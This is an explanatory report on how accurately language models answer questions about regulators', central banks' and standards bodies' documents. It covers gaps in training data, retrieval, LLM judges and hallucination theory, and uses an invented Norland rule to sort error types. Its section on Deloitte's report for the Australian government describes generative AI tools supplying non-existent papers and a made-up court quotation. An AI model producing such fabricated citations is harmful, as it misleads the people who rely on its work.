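# How reliable language models are on documents from regulators, central banks and standards bodies

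## The documents, how they reach a model, and how answers go wrong

Regulators, central banks and standards bodies publish a great deal of technical text, including rulebooks, guidance notes, committee reports and specifications. Banks, telecom companies and manufacturers use it to make decisions every day, but hardly anyone outside those trades writes about it. Many people with questions about these documents now ask a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Whether the answer is right depends partly on how the model's training data was assembled and partly on the text available to it when it answers.

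### The kinds of document

An institutional document here is any text that a regulator, central bank or standards body has issued. These texts look alike, with numbered paragraphs, defined terms and many uses of "shall" and "should", but their legal force varies widely and is hard to judge from their tone.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, published the report *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* in January 2013. Bankers call it BCBS 239. The committee has no legislative power, so its principles bind a bank only once a national authority writes them into its own rules or supervises against them. The committee addressed these principles to the banks it ranks as globally important and strongly suggested that national supervisors extend them to domestically important ones. A model's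 answer that a domestic bank "must" comply with BCBS 239 presents the committee's suggestion to supervisors as a duty on the bank.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, answers questions publicly through its Single Rulebook Q&A. A bank or supervisor asks how to apply, say, an article of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, and the EBA publishes a numbered answer on its website. The answers are not legally binding, but supervisors watch closely whether banks apply them, and a compliance officer who finds one that addresses their question will usually treat it as final.

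Guidance notes fall somewhere between advice and rules. In May 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued the supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. Supervisory statements set out what the PRA expects, while its rules contain the binding requirements. SS1/23 is aimed at firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A summary that omits this condition makes it seem that a small building society without such permission is also expected to carry out a large programme of work.

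3GPP, a partnership of regional telecom standards bodies, writes the specifications for mobile networks. Its TS 38.331, which is more than a thousand pages long, defines the messages that a 5G phone and a base station use to set up and manage their radio connection. Manufacturers follow the specification, though it is not law, because a phone that departs from it may not connect and because buyers write conformance into contracts. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so one wrong verb changes what an engineer has to build. 3GPP maintains several releases at the same time, and the same clause can differ between them.

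ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, sells voluntary standards, which acquire legal force when a legislator or a contract refers to them. An EU directive, for example, caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation asked the authorities to check filter cigarettes against those caps, and a Rotterdam court sided with it against the ISO method, which takes too little account of how a smoker's grip covers part of the filter. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed about the consequence. Its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that the foundation had access to the ISO texts and so could not rely on any other method. Whether a cigarette is legal therefore depends on the wording of a document that most smokers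 and most lawyers have never seen.

A small edit can change the meaning of a text like that. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) started from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary with 5,381 definitions, and produced subtly false versions, many of them by deleting a single phrase. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that defines the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Without "of a neural network", the definition still reads smoothly but is far too broad.

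### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, called the training data. They have the model predict each next token and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve the predictions. Information from a rulebook ends up spread across the parameters, usually more weakly if the text appeared rarely in the training data. The trained model has no copy of the rulebook in which it can look up Rule 7.

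A closed-book answer draws on that trace alone, with no document from the user and no search by the model. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested two compact models this way on questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. The models wrote plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. Both models, at around seven billion parameters, are far smaller than current commercial systems, so the findings illustrate how closed-book answers fail but can't be used to estimate how often the best models fail.

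The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Someone splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. A search program ranks the passages by how well they match a question, and the model receives the question with the best few passages (at most ten, in the system that Deußer and colleagues built). The model writes its answer from those passages, ideally citing the passage that supports each claim. A chatbot that searches the web before replying works on the same principle.

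With RAG, the difficulty shifts to finding the right text. Drafters reuse wording, so two clauses in different chapters can be almost identical and still differ in whom they cover or what they exempt. Deußer and colleagues used a similarity measure to check their Abu Dhabi questions for accidental duplicates between training and evaluation data. It flagged 139 pairs, but on inspection these were distinct obligations with similar wording. Stress testing for liquidity risk, for instance, appears under several rules. Such clauses are hard to distinguish with a search program that ranks by similarity.

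Experts are expensive, so many researchers have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the answers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, gives the instructions for one such judge in *FinePDFs* (2025), its account of a training dataset. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and the response under test. It gives a brief explanation, then outputs 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Hugging Face explicitly tells it not to assess whether the response is correct. This is sensible as long as the reference is right and complete. If the reference leaves out a condition, a response that leaves out the same condition gets full marks, and if a regulator has since amended the rule, the judge will penalise the up-to-date answer.

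### What gets into the training data

Much of the openly available training text is derived from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that is free to download. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept at most 1 MiB (about a million bytes) of any file. Web pages rarely reach that limit, but PDFs often do, and regulators and central banks publish most of their long documents as PDFs.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, measured the loss for the Common Crawl Foundation. The study uses some 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, for which other researchers had downloaded complete copies of the truncated files from the original websites. The cap had cut 23% of the documents, but these held 63% of the text because most of the text is in long files. PDFs of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the collection and contained 54% of its words.

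Even the first pages of a truncated PDF are usually lost, because a PDF normally stores the index to its contents at the end, which is the part that the cap removes. Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB again and ran two common text extractors on the fragments. One failed to open 97% of them. The other rebuilt the missing index and opened nearly all the files, but in 72% of cases found no text. They recovered 1.4% and 11.4% of the text respectively, so anyone who uses such tools on the crawl can't reach between 55% and 62% of all the text in the collection.

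Common Crawl has since raised the cap to 5 MiB. Applied to the same 2021 files, the new limit would still truncate documents holding 30% of the text, and Foppiano found that most of those fragments remain unreadable. These figures cover PDFs in general, and nobody has published separate ones for regulators' documents. The cap applies to file size, and images and embedded fonts take up most of a PDF. A plain thirty-page supervisory statement is therefore probably short enough to be kept whole, while a financial stability report full of charts, or a scanned circular from the 1990s, is much more likely to lose its text.

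Dataset builders can repair truncated PDFs by downloading them again. For FinePDFs, a dataset of about three trillion tokens, Hugging Face listed 303 million truncated PDFs, fetched 162 million of them and got 137 million usable files, or 45% of the list. The success rate fell steeply for older crawls because many of the links were dead. Regulators create such dead links when they reorganise their websites.

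Training data does include official documents. Hugging Face lists the US government's publishing site govinfo, a source it gives as NRC, several state legislatures and the legal portal Justia among the largest English sources in FinePDFs. Its list for other languages includes EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database), Spain's official gazette and several Japanese ministries. The problem is that each document appears only once or a few times among hundreds of millions of others, in whatever condition the processing left it.

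That condition deserves attention, because several routine cleaning steps bear on exactly the details that a compliance question asks about:

- *Tables.* A PDF is a set of instructions for drawing a page and has no inherent notion of a row or a column. Hugging Face found that many extracted tables had misaligned columns or missing headers. It repaired or removed the worst cases, though deleting every table had scored slightly better in its tests. Regulators often put limits, risk weights and deadlines in tables.
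- *Headers and footers.* To strip boilerplate, the pipeline looks for lines that repeat at the top and bottom of pages and deletes them. On a rulebook, that line is often where the version number and the effective date are.
- *Near-duplicates.* The pipeline compares documents by their overlapping wording and drops near-copies. Two editions of one rulebook that differ in a dozen clauses look like near-copies, and nothing in the method favours the edition in force. (It is not a certain loss. The racing records survived, to Hugging Face's surprise, probably because the names kept changing.)
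- *Scans.* For image-only pages, a vision model transcribes the text. On roughly one page in a thousand, blank or purely graphic, this model invented fluent paragraphs, which Hugging Face then had to hunt down and remove.

The effect on rulebooks in particular is an inference from how the steps work. Hugging Face did not test it.

Quality filtering comes last. To build a smaller dataset that is meant to be better, developers have a large model score a sample of documents, train a small classifier to predict those scores, and keep the documents the classifier rates highest. The scoring instructions for FinePDFs-Edu give high scores to text suited to teaching up to grade-school level and lower scores to text with concepts too complex for that age. Hugging Face kept the top 10% in each language. A paper on counterparty credit risk would probably score low. An alternative rubric, for instruction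 and question-answering content, gives administrative documents and meeting reports two points out of five, although Hugging Face used it only to discard spam from the main dataset. Long documents are scored on their first and last 2,048 tokens, which in a rulebook may be the table of contents and an annex. Of 583 million files identified as English, 207 million are in FinePDFs and 23 million in the educational version.

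Small models trained on the filtered text did better on the standard tests, which was a reason to use the filter. A likely explanation, given by Hugging Face, is that none of those tests requires graduate or expert knowledge. A developer who selects data by such scores will tend to filter out specialist material without noticing any harm.

### Paywalls, licences and blocked crawlers

ISO sells most of its standards, so they never reach a quality filter. ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale* bar the buyer from any use connected with artificial intelligence unless ISO, a national member body or an authorised distributor grants a separate licence. ISO explicitly lists evaluating models, embedding the text and prompting a model with it, as well as training and fine-tuning. It also opts out of the EU copyright exception that would otherwise let people mine lawfully accessible text.

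The ban on prompting affects everyday work. An engineer who buys a standard and pastes a clause into a chatbot breaches the licence unless the employer has arranged broader permission. Giving a model the text is the obvious way to make up for a gap in its training data, but it requires separate permission. The ban on evaluation makes it harder to find out how badly models do on these texts. The licence also covers only the edition purchased, so an organisation with a single-user licence can legitimately hold a copy that ISO has since replaced.

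ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, set similar limits for their own experts. In their *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they tell committee members to keep copyrighted work out of any tool not licensed by ISO, the IEC or a national member. Members may use a personal chatbot account to brainstorm, do research and polish emails, but not to refine or translate a draft standard. ANSI announced the second version of the guidance in June in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

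By contrast, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the European Commission had to grant access to harmonised standards, which manufacturers can follow to show that a product meets EU law. The case concerned toy safety, among other things. Euronews (2024) reported two incompatible readings of the ruling. The applicants' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, replied that access does not lift the copyright limits on reproducing or using a released text. National standards bodies then set up access platforms, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, a notice from a company that sells compliance software.

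The tobacco judgment of April 2026 went further and required free access to the ISO standards that the directive refers to, with the EU bearing the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that the Court had again left copyright untouched. ISO and the IEC had sued the Commission in December 2024. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists among their grounds that the Commission failed to consult them and never assessed whether a public interest justified disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.

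The rulings change less for training data than the headlines suggested. Standards bodies maintain that a citizen who can read a standard on a platform still has no right to copy it into a training corpus. ISO's opt-out also still stands. Much of what a model has learned about a paywalled standard probably comes from other people's accounts of it, such as course notes, vendor brochures, forum threads and consultants' summaries. These are often accurate about the standard's purpose but imprecise about what individual clauses require.

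Publishers of free documents can also keep crawlers away. They can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to skip some or all of a site's pages, or set the server to block them. Later crawls then miss those pages, but earlier crawls still contain what the site had already published. A model trained on the accumulated crawls may therefore learn an old rulebook but not the one that replaced it.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to the models people actually use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training corpora. They have the means to run their own crawls, download truncated files again and license paywalled text, and they may well have done all of that. Ejaz and colleagues, who tested commercial models on ISO vocabulary, had to assume that standards documents were in the training data. Open datasets like FinePDFs show which obstacles exist and roughly how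 large they are. Outsiders can only infer a leading model's coverage from these datasets or from how well the model answers.

### Six ways to get one question wrong

An invented example helps distinguish the possible errors. Suppose a country called Norland has a payments regulator, and Rule 7.3 of its rulebook requires a payment firm to notify the regulator when a bank holding more than 20% of the firm's client money loses its investment-grade credit rating. The firm must do so within five business days of learning of the loss. Before 1 January 2026, the limit was ten business days. In June 2026 a compliance officer asks a model: "Must a payment firm in Norland tell the regulator when a bank holding its client money loses its investment-grade rating, and how quickly?"

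The right answer is yes, within five business days, if the bank holds more than 20% of the client money, under Rule 7.3.

| Error | What the model answers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Five business days, above 20%, under Rule 7.14 | Chapter 7 ends at Rule 7.9 |
| Wrong provision | One business day, under Rule 4.6 | Rule 4.6 exists and covers a shortfall in client money |
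| Wrong jurisdiction | Three business days, under section 12 of the Client Money Code | The code belongs to neighbouring Sudland |
| Superseded version | Ten business days, above 20%, under Rule 7.3 | This was correct until 31 December 2025 |
| Omitted condition | Five business days, under Rule 7.3 | The 20% condition is missing |
| Invented threshold | Five business days, above 25%, under Rule 7.3 | No version of the rule contains the figure 25% |

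Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Anyone with the rulebook open can see within a minute that Rule 7.14 does not exist, and a simple program could check this too. The substance of that answer is correct, though, so a reader who rejects it because of the citation loses correct information. The officer can catch the invented threshold by reading Rule 7.3. The omitted condition takes a more careful reading to notice, since every word of the answer matches the text. Looking up the citation does little by itself to reveal the wrong provision, because Rule 4.6 exists and sets a deadline of one business day, but for a different event. The superseded version is perhaps the hardest to catch, because an officer who checks the answer against a PDF saved last autumn will find that everything matches.

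They also do different kinds of damage. The old ten-day deadline could make the firm late with a mandatory notification. The missing condition would lead it to send unnecessary notifications, which usually only wastes time. But if an answer leaves out a condition that narrows an exemption, the firm breaks the law in good faith.

Much of the literature calls all of these errors hallucinations. This report uses the word for a statement presented as fact that is false or that the cited source does not support. Researchers define it in different ways, which affects the error rates they report. A study that counts only non-existent references would find one error in the table. A study that checks whether a passage in the document collection supports each claim could accept the ten-day answer if the collection still contains the 2025 rulebook. An unsupported citation, which points to a real document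 that does not support the claim, is a separate category from a fabricated citation and is generally harder to detect.

### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

A 2025 report by the consulting firm Deloitte contained both kinds of bad citation. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July. According to Paoli (2025), in the Fortune article *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

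Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, caught the error because he happened to know the work of Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law at the same university. He saw a book credited to her that he had never heard of, with a title outside her field. Few readers know the annexes of a banking rulebook well enough to catch a similar error there.

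The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* give more detail. A journalist's enquiry of 22 August listed two invented books attributed to Crawford, one of them cited on five pages, and an apparently invented law review article attributed to another scholar. It also listed a real article by Terry Carney that the report had cited under a false title. According to the enquiry, Deloitte cited this article to support a recommendation about software architecture, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, the citation was unsupported as well as garbled. Deloitte later conceded that the report's summary of a Federal Court case, *Amato*, also contained errors.

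The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte told Australia's finance department that staff had also used generative AI for two publishing tasks, summarising a legal case and completing and formatting citations, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. Completing a citation means supplying a title, year or page number that is missing from the draft, and a model without access to the source can invent a plausible one. In October Deloitte's chief executive wrote in a letter of apology (Deloitte (2025)) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

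The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the finance department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid this amount, less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract. Deloitte has maintained throughout that the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations.

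The false citations that were found were to scholarship and case law, not to a regulator's rules. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it gives an idea of how long corrections can take. Deloitte put the report and an accompanying statement through what it called a comprehensive independent review, directed by its chief risk officer, and delivered corrected versions on 26 September 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, with further corrections, according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

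## How training frequency affects what a model can recall

Models answer closed-book questions correctly far more often when many training documents mention the relevant fact than when few do. Most institutional documents belong to the long tail, the many texts and facts that each appear only rarely in training data, so models are less likely to answer questions about them correctly from memory.

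Models recall rare facts less reliably partly because training nudges the parameters towards a fact each time it comes up. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that the expected adjustment is proportional to how often the fact occurs. A rare fact gets few adjustments, and later ones for more common material can overwrite them. Rare facts can also be lost when the model writes, because many systems drop the least likely candidates for the next word, and the right word for a rare fact is often among them.

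### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, were among the first to trace this effect to whole training datasets. To count the training documents from which a model could have learned the answer to each test question, they ran an entity linker, a program that spots names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a public database of people, places and things. The program took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile and ROOTS, the training datasets for the open model families GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

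They then took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked out the main entity in each question and in its answer. A document counted as relevant if it contained both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

This is a rough measure, since a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 question-document pairs by hand and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something useful. Simpler counts did worse. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mentioned only one of them.

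BLOOM-176B, the largest BLOOM model, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. Every other model tested showed the same trend. Size also helped, with BLOOM-176B over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

To test whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well human annotators answered Natural Questions with the background text in front of them. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the wording and logic of those questions can't explain the models' failures.

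Researchers ran a retraining experiment to test whether the correlation was causal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, and the deletion made little difference.

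This is good evidence that documents cause recall when many of them cover a fact, although the comparison isn't perfectly clean. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The result is much less informative about facts that few documents cover, which include most clauses of a rulebook. If a model fails both with five documents and with none, we can't tell how many it would have needed.

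Kandpal and colleagues also asked whether larger models would solve the problem. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. They then extended the line to estimate the size needed to match human accuracy. They give this as a quadrillion parameters (10<sup>15</sup>) in their introduction, but as more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) in the section with the calculation. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. The results on newer models below suggest that the forecast was wrong. It assumes that developers enlarge BLOOM without changing anything else, but they have since made many other changes.

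Their finding about additional data is probably more durable. They ranked the trivia questions by number of relevant documents in each of five datasets, and the rankings were very similar (correlations between 0.87 and 0.97). Facts that are rare in one collection of web text are rare in the others too. If that holds for regulation, another crawl of the web will add many more pages about the Basel Committee but hardly any about paragraph 47 of one of its reports.

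At around the same time, Mallen and colleagues ran a similar study using a question set called PopQA. They estimated frequency from proxies such as an entity's popularity on Wikipedia, rather than by counting documents. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Mallen's team also found that accuracy closely followed frequency and that retrieval helped with rare facts. Popularity is much easier to measure than document counts, but it exists only for things that have a Wikipedia page.

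Rarity in the training data does much less harm when the model is given the relevant text. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on questions about rarely seen facts, which became the easiest. A simple keyword search that supplied three Wikipedia paragraphs also helped at every frequency. But these gains depend on finding the right passage, and Wikipedia is easier to search than a rulebook full of near-identical clauses.

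### Facts that appear only once

These experiments measure how often particular models fail. Researchers have separately studied the theoretical minimum failure rate for any model, however good its design, given how its training data is distributed. Their work builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

If many items appear exactly once in a sample, the sample has probably missed many others. Suppose a regulator's helpdesk logs 1,000 enquiries, and 200 of them are each about a different provision that appears only once in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next enquiry will be about a provision not in the log is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

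Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this to training data. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. (That 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.) They also assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. A calibrated model gives about the right total probability to statements that weren't in its training data. But nothing in that data shows which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false. Its hallucination rate therefore can't fall much below the share of training facts that appear exactly once, called singletons.

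Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Take N training examples, each a question with its answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

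$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |E<sub>c</sub>| is the number of plausible wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question with the fewest. The term with N allows for chance variation in a finite sample. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|. It is the difference between the total probability of these answers under the model and their total probability under the distribution behind the training data.

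The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each question has a single right answer, drawn at random from equally likely options and independently of the answers to other questions.
- The training data contains no errors, and there is only one way to word each fact.
- Users' questions follow the same distribution as the questions in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound, because real training data contains mistakes and states the same fact in many ways.

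Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, given as a day and a month, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is roughly 145.5/10,000, or 1.5 points. With perfect calibration, δ is zero, and the model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

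The same theorem gives a matching upper bound, showing that some calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about 20.1% on this data. A model that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed at random for everyone else would have an error rate near that. All its errors would be about people who never appeared in training. It could get every singleton right, since the theorem uses singletons to estimate how many other people are missing from the training data.

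The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose the other 80 million statements cover four million celebrities with 20 mentions each. Singletons then make up 83% of the people in the data. The bound is still 18%, because it is calculated as if users asked about each person as often as the training data mentions them. The error rate will be much higher for users who ask mainly about obscure people, and likewise for a compliance department, which asks mainly about obscure clauses.

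The example works only with a very large sample. The third term grows to about 12 points with a million statements and about 90 with 10,000, which makes the inequality useless. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound has a smaller correction for sample size, about 7 points at 10,000 statements, but it depends even more heavily on false statements outnumbering true ones.

Many facts in rulebooks don't meet that requirement. A notification deadline, for example, is usually a common figure such as three, ten or thirty days. With only ten plausible wrong answers, the second term is 20 points, which cancels the whole singleton rate in the example. If the question is whether a clause uses "shall" or "should", there is only one wrong answer and the bound is useless. The bound works better for rule numbers, file references and exact dates, although these aren't random either, because regulators number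 their rules in sequence and many prefer them to take effect on 1 January.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. The paper's models, trained on chemical formulas or DNA sequences, made more correct new predictions when the training data held more singletons. Regulation also has conventions, so a model that has never seen Norland's Rule 7.3, the invented rule on client money, might still guess "five business days" because many real rules use that period. The guess would sometimes be right, but a wrong guess would also look normal.

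The theory also has little bearing on facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about these facts, which include references to published books and articles, since most publications are listed in many places. Invented references like those in Deloitte's report for the Australian government must therefore have other causes, such as the model's limited capacity to store what it has seen. In Kandpal's results, BLOOM-176B also wrongly answered about three-quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents, which a bound based on singletons can't explain.

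#### Base models and abstention

The bound is mathematically true of any model, but it is only a meaningful constraint when δ is small. δ tends to be small in base models, which have finished their main training on text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. If a model put too much or too little total probability on its more confident answers, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the discrepancy.

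A base model also tends to guess, because it outputs "I don't know" only about as often as its training text does, and people rarely publish a document to say that they don't know something. Further training can change this. In the birthday example, a model that recalls the birthday of everyone in its training data and answers "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. The bound still holds because δ has risen to 20 percentage points. The model assigns 100% probability to each reply it gives, including the abstentions, but only 80% of the answers in the training distribution match those replies.

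So a commercial chatbot's error rate can fall below the bound. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that never hallucinates would be easy to build from a database of answers and a calculator, if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Whether developers move real models in that direction depends partly on how benchmarks score "I don't know", and most give it no credit.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work within Kalai and Vempala's framework and show that any model that produces statements from outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Collecting more data alone doesn't change this. To avoid errors in this idealised setting, a model has to keep to statements in its training data or abstain.

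#### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound on data whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, simple language models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, with fields such as actor, title, director and year, and had it generate 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. An increase half as large is still consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

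Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformer models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on synthetic biographies. Again, fewer singletons led to fewer false statements. They also deliberately made T5-Small overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This cut its hallucination rate by about 40% and left its accuracy on direct questions about the same. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

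The relationship therefore runs in the predicted direction, at least in small models with tidy artificial data. Miao and Kearns didn't try to verify the inequality because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so their results can't be used to calculate an error rate for a large commercial model. They conclude that developers shouldn't remove duplicates from training data indiscriminately. This is plausible for rulebooks, since deleting the second and third copies of a document turns its facts into singletons. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper.)

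### Stored but not recalled

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Kandpal and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, and their title implies that the models had failed to learn. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates the two, even for models whose parameters and training data are secret.

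WikiProfile is a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The test for encoding recreates the conditions under which the model probably encountered the fact. The model sees the original passage, about 116 words on average, up to just before the key name, and has to continue it. In a variant, the passage ends with a direct question. The model answers eight times, and a fact counts as encoded if, on at least one of these two tasks, more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are right.

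Calderon and colleagues test recall by removing the passage and asking four questions. In two, the answer is the name that comes later in the text (where did Oasis play its first gig?). The other two run in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model has to pass the same threshold on all four. They run the recall test with and without thinking, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers, but they always run the encoding test without it so that the model can't work out an answer it hasn't stored.

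The study collected more than four million answers from 13 models. The strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of all facts without thinking (26–34% according to the paper's results section) and 11–12% with thinking.

Encoding requires only one success out of two, whereas recall requires four out of four. This difference makes the gap between them look larger than it would if both tests were equally strict, but it doesn't create the gap. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 without thinking still could not recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

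Rare facts suffer much more at the recall stage. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-viewed, and gave these figures for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Thinking raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points and of the popular ones by 11, closing a good part of the gap. In models designed to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mostly helps a model recall what it has stored. Thinking also made these models' answers more consistent, which counts against the explanation that it simply varies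 the answers until one happens to be right.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse and 83% when asked directly. The gap disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. Many questions about rulebooks are reverse questions, because the text gives the number before the duty ("7.3 A payment firm must notify…"), while a compliance officer knows the situation and wants the number. On this evidence, a model should be better at describing Rule 7.3 than at naming it, and better still at picking it from a list, though nobody seems to have tested this with rules.

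These results revise the older account more than they contradict it, because small models do lack a lot of knowledge. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. As models grow, they encode more of the facts, and failures of recall make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The extrapolation to a quadrillion parameters was based on models for which both kinds of failure were counted as ignorance.

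### From Wikipedia to rulebooks

GPT-5's 95% figure is for facts from Wikipedia and can't be applied to banking regulation. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in training, and they warn that their findings may not hold for other sources. Even the least-viewed fifth of their facts come from pages that other websites copy and summarise. A clause on page 60 of a supervisor's PDF lacks both advantages, and it may have been cut off, filtered out or never collected.

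Version 1.6 of Dolma, an open training dataset, takes about four-fifths of its tokens from general web crawls, according to the breakdown in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). Wikipedia and Wikibooks are listed as a separate source, at 0.1% of tokens. The breakdown lists no legal or regulatory collection, so any rulebook in Dolma presumably came from the crawls. Some open datasets do include such a collection. *Common Corpus* (2025) has a section of government text, including regulation, and describes such text as full of fixed terms and repetitive formulations. This repetition probably helps a model learn the style of a rule more than the content of any particular one.

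Reasoning can't help a model recall a clause it never encoded. The model may still reach the right answer, but Calderon and colleagues regard such answers as less reliable, because they may be inferences or educated guesses. A user who turns on a model's reasoning for a question about an obscure circular may get only a better-argued guess.

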